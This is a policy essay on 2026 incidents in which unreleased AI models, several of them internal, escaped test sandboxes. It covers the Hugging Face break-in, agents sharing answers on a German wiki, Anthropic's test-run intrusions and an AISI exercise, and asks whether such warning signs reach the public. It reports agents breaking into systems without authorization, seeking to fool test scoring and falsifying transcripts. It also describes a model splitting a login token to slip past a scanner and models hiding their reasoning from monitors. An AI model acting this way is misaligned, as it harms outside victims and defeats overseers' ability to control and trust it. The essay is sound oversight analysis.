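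But averages can hide the rare events that do change policy, and the theory of change depends on those. In the United States, oil spills happened for years before one led to a strong law. Nohrstedt and colleagues point to Chile and Japan, two rich countries whose disasters were similarly severe by their own past standards. Chile's score for disaster policy rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale, while Japan's hardly moved. Publicity didn't cause that difference, but without it neither government would have faced much pressure to act.

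Preparation may account for some of these differences. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* essay is pessimistic but still recommends preparing for warning shots, citing the invasion of Iraq as an example. Some American officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and they used the September 11 attacks to do so even though Iraq had little to do with them. People with a good AI bill ready could use an imperfect warning in the same way, but only if legislators have heard about it.

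There are also reasons to expect some warning before a catastrophe. AI models are highly skilled in some areas but have poor judgment in others, and companies replace them every few months. A model might therefore attempt something drastic before it can succeed. Such failures are especially likely during internal deployment. A failed attempt to sabotage a developer's own research, however, would have no victim outside the company to detect it, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

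COVID-19 is weaker evidence of indifference to warning shots than it first appears, because nobody has established where the virus came from. Defenders of risky research could reasonably say that the research might have had nothing to do with the pandemic. An AI developer will often have records that could settle what its model did. If it withholds them, the public may hear about an incident but be unable to agree on whether AI was to blame.

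## The 2026 incidents involving unreleased models

In 2026, AI models being tested at Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government institute reached people or computer systems outside the tests. Several of these models were available only within the companies that developed them, so the incidents show whether a warning sign can become public without the model being released, how long that takes, and how much outsiders can then check.

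### An email from Mythos Preview

Anthropic disclosed the first incident in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. During a safety test, the model escaped a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep it off the internet, and emailed a researcher, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Broke Containment and Emailed a Researcher During Testing*. If the test took place after Anthropic's staff received the model on February 24, the public heard about it within six weeks.

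The only known witness was working for the project, so Anthropic could probably have kept the incident quiet. It disclosed the incident anyway, which is evidence that companies don't always hide what their private models do. But Anthropic was also explaining why it was withholding a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the escape supported that explanation. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that when similar incidents followed in the summer, some commentators wondered whether they were stunts to show off the developers' new tools. Outsiders could not settle the question because they had neither the model nor its logs.

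### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. The company said autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that it had detected and analyzed the attack largely with its own AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were, but on July 21 OpenAI disclosed that they were its own.

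AI agents taking a test of hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, looking for anything that might help them pass. Two models were involved, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and that only a few of its staff used, did most of the damage. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but the copies under test ran with reduced safeguards.

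OpenAI's staff had seen several earlier signs. Around May 26, an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using a software server as a message board, but they decided the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded that server, staff discovered someone had gained administrator control of it. They shut it down, fixed some weaknesses and restarted the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the message board meant, and conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

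The public therefore learned of the problem eight weeks after someone at OpenAI first saw part of it. For most of that time, the problem stayed unknown because the people who saw the separate pieces did not connect them, rather than because of secrecy.

OpenAI found the cause through its own monitoring, not through Hugging Face's announcement. On July 19, the monitoring flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and the next day investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the files the agents had left behind. OpenAI would probably have discovered the break-in that week even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. But by then the attack was already public, so OpenAI could no longer settle the matter privately. It might have disclosed the attack anyway, since Fortune (2026) reported that earlier the same week OpenAI had described another escape by the same unreleased model,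 apparently without any victim forcing it to.

At first, outsiders learned much more from the victim, Hugging Face, than from the developer, OpenAI. Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, when OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face could describe what the agents had done to its computers, but only OpenAI had records of their reasoning.

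OpenAI let outside investigators read some of those records. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after secret information they could use in the test, which others mistakenly took to mean the answers.

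OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. The signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the incident were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the findings, although METR said it had left out nothing important beyond what the text noted. METR acknowledged considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected its editing decisions but that it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice when METR asked for more data. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford still thought the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

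### A message board on a German wiki

In late August, independent researchers were searching the internet for traces of unauthorized AI agents, Reuters reported. They found some on DseWiki, an almost abandoned German website for programmers. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which the researchers published on collusion.wiki on September 4, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used DseWiki to share answers during a timed test. The researchers thought these were internal agents, and probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

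The posts began on May 24. According to Willison, a moderator of the wiki noticed them on June 2 and deleted them as spam. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first came to the site on June 21. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return in early July. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had found the message board and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the posts 75 days before the public did. METR's investigation was unlikely to reveal the episode. It dealt with the Hugging Face attack and covered a period, set by OpenAI, that began on June 26, after the agents had written nearly all their posts.

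Nolan writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so it did not belong in a report on that incident, and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. The company also argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such events. But two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face attack, and Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

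This is the clearest case of a warning sign that a company apparently knew about and did not disclose. It became public because the agents happened to write on a site that keeps old versions of its pages. The posts are public, so outsiders can check more of this incident than of any other, but they cannot see the agents' reasoning or tell which model was involved. After the report, volunteers found more sites that the agents had used. Fortune (2026) reported 12 within days, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) said the search was continuing.

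### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day, told the organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

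The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Each was assigned to break into a fictional company's computers in an exercise, and its instructions said that it had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other about the set-up. When the models came across real systems, they attacked those instead. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 carried on.

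Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Other outsiders saw a trace of the Mythos 5 incident but did not recognize it as the work of an AI. The model had uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and the library's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, as it would have removed any hacker's work. The moderator of the German wiki also failed to recognize that an AI was responsible. Hugging Face did recognize its intruder as an AI.

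In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in in a set of tests that its first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. After this discovery, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the January incident at least seven months after it happened.

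Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, the company wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning.

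Anyone who read only the July announcement would have drawn a milder conclusion from the same events. Outsiders could not challenge that conclusion at the time because Anthropic had not yet published any of the records. Anthropic has since released the full Mythos 5 transcript and given METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents.

### A test run by the British government

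The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests developers' models. On July 28 its staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. They began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reported. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity had started on July 25. According to the technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

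AISI's *Incident Report* appeared on August 4, a week after the discovery, with a 35-page technical report. The institute published despite having good reason to be embarrassed, since it had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off some of their safeguards and not told them what was off limits online. It also published faster than OpenAI acted on its own warning signs in May and June.

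The comparison favors government observers, but only weakly. AISI has no products to sell or investors to reassure, which should make it more candid than a company. Its test was also easier to monitor, with 122 runs compared with the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just admitted to worse incidents, so AISI risked less by disclosing its own than the first organization to do so. Both models were already available to at least some customers, so the case doesn't show what a government would do with alarming findings about a model unknown to the public.

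### How each incident came out

| Incident | Model's status | First noticed by | Time from event to publication | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's email | Internal | A researcher on the project | Unknown | Almost nothing |
| Hugging Face | Mainly internal | The victim | 5 days (victim), 10 days (OpenAI) | The victim's records, then METR's findings |
| German wiki | Probably internal | A moderator, as spam | 103 days | The posts themselves |
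| Anthropic's first three | One internal, two since released | Anthropic, in a search | Up to 4 months | Later, one full transcript |
| Anthropic's fourth | An early version, before release | Anthropic, while preparing records | At least 7 months | Little, until METR reports |
| AISI's test | Released, but with safeguards off | AISI | 10 days | A 35-page technical report |

The Hugging Face attack was the only incident that became public because the victim noticed harm and understood the cause. That attack led to the discovery of others. It prompted Anthropic's first search, and preparing the records for METR exposed the January break-in. Without Hugging Face's security team, the public might still not know about any of Anthropic's four incidents, whose victims had apparently either noticed nothing or not understood what they saw. The volunteers who found the wiki were also searching after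 the attack had put rogue agents in the news, though they may have had other reasons to look.

Most of these incidents came to light because of one successful detection, so they are not independent evidence that warnings reach the public. Only Mythos Preview's email and AISI's test became known without outside prompting, and AISI may have been more alert than usual in the week after OpenAI's announcement.

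### What governments and others did next

At a hearing the following week, Senator Maria Cantwell cited OpenAI's disclosure while discussing the need for federal testing of AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Within days, six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Rep. Lieu's office website. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes two more bills from the same weeks. One would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and the other would let the government suspend even the internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

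A bill that appears within days of an event was probably already in preparation. The attack may therefore explain the timing of these bills and the attention they got better than it explains their contents, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

The Senate's main response came about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, after further details had emerged. On September 10, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Josh Hawley was opening an investigation into the break-in. According to midian182, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence" and sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions. Senator Richard Blumenthal had written to Altman separately the day before. This sequence fits the research suggesting that policy windows open as evidence accumulates rather than after a single shock. If the August reports and the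 wiki posts had stayed private, the Senate would have had much less to investigate.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Altman declined an invitation to appear, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Hawley suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, and senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would hand the lead to China. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the attack and similar incidents across the industry. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. METR could supply some of those facts only because OpenAI had let METR's staff in.

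The attack clearly caused several other reactions, because the people involved said so. On September 4, three state lawmakers called the agents' behavior a "warning shot" and urged AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in, asking a California court to bar the company's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless.

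There is little evidence beyond timing to link other events to the incidents. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter linked the letter's concerns to the Hugging Face attack in its own commentary. Collecting so many signatures would normally take more than a week, so the organizers had probably started before they knew about the attack.

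The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, among other subjects. The incidents were evidently relevant to the inquiry, but they may not have prompted it. The evidence that they led to President Trump's AI task force is weaker still. Trump announced the task force on October 4, according to the Washington Examiner, but he had dismissed AI risks as a "hoax" on September 14, when both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki were already public. He may have changed his mind in those three weeks, but nothing reported so far shows that the incidents were the reason.

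The incidents demonstrably prompted letters, bills, hearings, a lawsuit and one company's search of its own records. These reactions show that officials paid attention, but none is a binding rule.

### Two readings of the same events

These incidents count against the argument about lost warning signs because the signs became public. The worst one involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and within three months the public had accounts from both the victim and the developer, as well as an outside investigation. Members of Congress were alarmed by the model without having used it.

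Releasing the models would not have revealed this behavior sooner. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Millions of customers could therefore have used the public versions without seeing anything similar. The second premise of the argument, that most public warning signs arise because outsiders use or test a model, is false for these incidents.

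The incidents support the argument because of how late, and by what route, the warning signs became public. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorized internet access eight weeks before the company disclosed anything, and in that time the problem grew from a few agents leaving notes to hundreds attacking another company. If outsiders had heard about the May incidents in May, someone might have asked why the tests were still running in July. The wiki stayed hidden for 75 days after OpenAI apparently found it, and the January break-in stayed hidden for at least seven months. Most of these disclosures happened because one victim was vigilant, volunteers read an obscure website or a company decided to look.

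The incidents show that the public can get warnings about models it cannot use, but they also suggest that such warnings come late and depend on luck. Most of the delays were between a week and a few months, similar to the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. At the present pace of AI progress, delays of that length still left time for hearings, but they would be more dangerous if models were improving several times as fast.

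The incidents also provide little evidence about how companies treat the warning signs that matter most to the argument. Nearly all of the incidents involved hacking, and most involved computers that belonged to someone other than the developer. A dangerous new ability or the sabotage of a developer's own research could occur without involving anyone else's computers.

### Why nobody can count the incidents that stayed hidden

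Suppose that a fraction *f* of all such incidents becomes public, and that *k* have done so. The expected number still hidden is then

*k*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

The number of known incidents, *k*, is 8 if we count the four main episodes and the wiki, with each of Anthropic's break-ins as a separate incident. If 80% of incidents become public, about 2 remain hidden. If only 10% do, about 72 remain hidden. The known cases are consistent with either figure because they contain no information about *f*, the share of incidents that become public.

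The two published rates of tests going wrong differ by a factor of roughly 1,900. Agents took unauthorized action in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about 0.004% of the runs it covered. AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet for a hacking exercise, whereas Anthropic was checking a large collection of tests in which internet access was merely possible. Neither rate can be applied to another company's tests, let alone to everyday internal use.

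Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking the fish they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can be applied to incidents. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its large scan found the same three plus one more, so the estimate is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that the searches missed none. That is mildly reassuring about break-ins at Anthropic, but the company ran both searches on its own records, and both looked for signs of internet access. Both would miss an incident that left no such sign, and the estimate would still be four.

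The records can also mislead. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake.

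A larger collection of cases would not solve the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, but these are also cases that somebody noticed and reported. A company that has never searched its records has as few incidents to report as one that searched thoroughly and found none. Estimating how often such incidents happen would require every developer to search in the same way and publish how much it had checked.

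## What people inside AI developers do with warning signs

A warning sign that the public never sees may still have alarmed the developer's staff, who can do more about a misbehaving model than the public can. If so, internal deployment changes who sees warning signs, perhaps for the better, rather than eliminating them.

### Why insiders might be the better audience

A developer's staff can read a model's full sessions and reasoning and look up how it was trained. If the model gives a strange answer, they can rerun the task a hundred times, or try it on earlier snapshots to find out when in training the behavior appeared. If the behavior looks dangerous, they can cut off access to the model the same day without affecting customers.

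When a problem alarms the public, it is also usually the developer who fixes it. After Bing's chatbot frightened people in 2023, Microsoft shortened the conversations. If staff take a problem seriously from the start, the public has nothing to add to this kind of fix, and nobody outside the company gets hurt in the meantime.

People inside AI developers often see fewer warning signs than they could. Alan Chan, of the research institute GovAI, told reporters that developers often had not switched on safeguards for their internal models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The Claude models that broke into three organizations during tests lacked the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing at Hugging Face. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to search the agents' records "super, super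 unreliable".

A model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. Mills reports, from sources at or close to Anthropic and OpenAI, that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. That would weaken one of the main advantages staff have over users, which is access to the model's reasoning.

### OpenAI's long-running model

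The best-documented case of insiders acting on a warning involves an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. Around May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Staff who tried the model on other work found it just as persistent in getting around restrictions.

One task came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, escaped and posted its entry on GitHub.

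On another task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the server that graded the work. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. It wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain its instructions during long runs, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. Staff then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

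This is strong evidence for the relocation claim. Outsiders had seen a trace of the first failure because the model's contest entry was briefly public. Other contestants copied its technique, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They saw a clever way to train a language model, while OpenAI's staff knew that the model had broken out of its sandbox to post the entry.

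But the repair did not cover everything OpenAI was doing. The company published its account on July 20, a day before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which the same unreleased model had reportedly taken part. Staff had responded well to the warning in everyday internal use, but the attack came from inside a test in which OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off.

OpenAI paused access to one model after the earlier failures. It reacted more strongly to the attack, pausing its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Publicity may not explain the stronger reaction, since a break-in at another company is more serious than a forbidden upload. Still, Altman's remark suggests that even a chief executive with full access to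 the internal evidence can be moved more by an event with a victim.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models without citing a particular warning sign. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security first, so it moved the start from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

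Anthropic's delay shows that a leading developer can hold back training while competing with other developers, even in the month of its stock market debut. It is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to an alarming discovery, because Anthropic says there was none.

Anthropic's 42-day delay of one training run may also have done little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones them by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can use the six weeks to find improvements that make the run better when it starts.

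This estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If the weights are much harder to steal by January, the delay was useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to 14 days while AI speeds up its own development, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same group's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A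 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day version delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer of a 14-day wait per generation of Claude so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He optimistically supposes that six more generations would follow once AI starts improving itself. Six such waits would add at most 84 days of delay.

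A two-week wait before a model can be used for capabilities research could help staff notice warning signs. Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior appeared only after its 24-hour review, and two weeks would give staff longer to look. But some problems may appear only when a model does capabilities research, the one use the wait forbids, so staff would not see them until the wait ended.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic has given up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. If so, the public's confidence in the delay depends on employees being willing to talk.

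### How a warning gets lost inside a company

Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several at different companies said their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. The employees' fears show that some of the people closest to the models do not trust executives to act on warnings, though they do not prove that any executive has suppressed one.

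Pressure to get work done can also suppress a warning before it reaches an executive. When OpenAI's new monitor stops a session, the employee using the model reviews what happened and can let the session continue if the alarm was false. That employee knows the task best but also wants it finished.

People get used to alarms, especially false ones, and an engineer who sees a model misbehave every week may stop mentioning it. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less. That is sensible, because staff will ignore a monitor that keeps stopping them for nothing, but each adjustment also means deciding which odd behavior no longer deserves attention. In incidents that OpenAI rated as minor, the model explored other machines its user was running and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. It also issued a command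 to shut down every program it was allowed to shut down, which failed only because the system timed out.

Staff at AI developers can apparently get used to individual glitches and dismiss them, yet still be alarmed by how quickly AI is improving. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, wrote in July that the recent pace of progress had been a shock.

A repair may also remove a behavior without removing its cause. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training them to remember addressed a real cause, since a model that forgets a restriction is likely to break it. But forgetting doesn't explain the split login token, because the model wrote that it was evading the scanner. A better monitor would catch that trick, but the model would be just as inclined to look for another. That inclination is hard to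 train away because developers improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests and so can reward cheating. Gioino reports that in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training a second time. The second escape may have had a different cause, but it shows that the first repairs were not enough.

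Even when several people notice a warning sign, it can go unaddressed if each of them sees only part of it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic took at least seven months to find evidence of one break-in in its own records. Responsibility can also be unclear at senior levels. In October, three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed sent the company a letter about safety addressed to three separate bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

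### Telling the public

Employees who cannot get a response inside the company can try outside it. They have done so openly in letters and anonymously through reporters.

The largest open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on July 28. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, all from people at companies building frontier models, and the total later reached 1,386. The letter says that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and warns that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, though they do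 not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei signed the open letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Nolan (2026) noted the senior executives on the list in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter was therefore not a protest against management, and signing it was probably safe for most employees.

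The letter shows that many insiders were worried but describes no incident, test result or unreleased model, so readers had to take the insiders' judgment on trust. A skeptic could answer that people who build AI have always tended to think it is about to change everything.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Researchers at five companies might all want to slow down, but if each thinks the others want to race, none will propose it. A public letter can correct that belief even if the signers learn nothing new about AI from it.

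Mills's report, published by Axios on November 24, relied on more than two dozen sources. They said that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than the released ones, and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some sources thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether.

The sources also described a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. That would make the gap between internal and public models permanent, and presumably neither company was eager to announce it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

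Nobody can check such a report. Mills's sources are anonymous, and the report gives no transcript, score or model name to support their claims about containment. With two dozen sources, it does not depend on one disgruntled employee, but the two companies have thousands of staff, and those who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than the rest. The report is good evidence that people inside both companies were having a serious argument, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the models were.

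### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. The three said she had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

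OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

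Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account of being fired by OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on October 8. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He said that board members and top executives knew this, and that he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

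Both sides say that OpenAI objected to how the three handled information. They disagree about whether the rules at the time forbade what the three did, and whether this objection was the real reason. Outsiders can't settle either question without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, which the company has not published.

The beliefs of the remaining staff matter more to whether warnings reach the public. Suppose that 50 people know about a dangerous behavior, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the public. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance, the total falls to about 39%. If the company instead lets only ten people know, it falls to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and real employees influence one another, but a company can make a public warning much less likely by limiting who knows,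 without threatening anybody. Only a few of OpenAI's staff used the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Leaks can also obstruct people trying to deal with a problem from inside. On September 1, the news site The Information reported concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. The three deny being the article's source and say it undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor.

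The dismissals attracted attention. Huo (2026) reported the dispute for NPR in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. On October 31, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue OpenAI's pause on its models until there was independent oversight. The researchers' letter had warned that the models were becoming harder to monitor, and this warning might have gone almost unnoticed without the dispute over the dismissals.

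### Where insiders need outsiders

A developer's staff can repair their own model, but they have no authority over anyone else's. Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability *g* months before its closest rival. If it sees a warning and postpones its own arrival by *d* months, while the rival carries on as before, the capability reaches the world later by

min(*d*, *g*).

A company with a two-month lead can delay the danger by at most two months, even if it pauses for a year, and a company in second place can't delay it at all. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one company acting alone on even a frightening private warning can't delay the danger by much more than that.

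| Response to a warning | Can one company's insiders do it alone? | Who else has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or retrain a model | Yes | Nobody |
| Delay their own next training run | Yes, if they accept losing some of their lead | Nobody |
| Stop an intrusion into someone else's computers | Partly | The victim, who may have stolen passwords to change |
| Agree on limits with other developers | No | Rivals, who need a reason to believe the warning |
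| Set binding limits for the whole industry | No | Lawmakers, and usually enough voters to make them act |
| Limit development in other countries | No | Foreign governments |

Balesni's work attempted the fourth of these responses, an agreement among developers. Korbak and colleagues write that it could succeed only through extensive communication with people outside the company. Even between friendly competitors, one company must show the other enough evidence to justify giving something up, and companies often forbid their employees to share that kind of information.

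One company can also influence the others without an agreement, through the pressure from recruits, customers and the press that Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". This can work only for practices that outsiders know about, so a warning that staff handle in complete secrecy puts no pressure on other companies.

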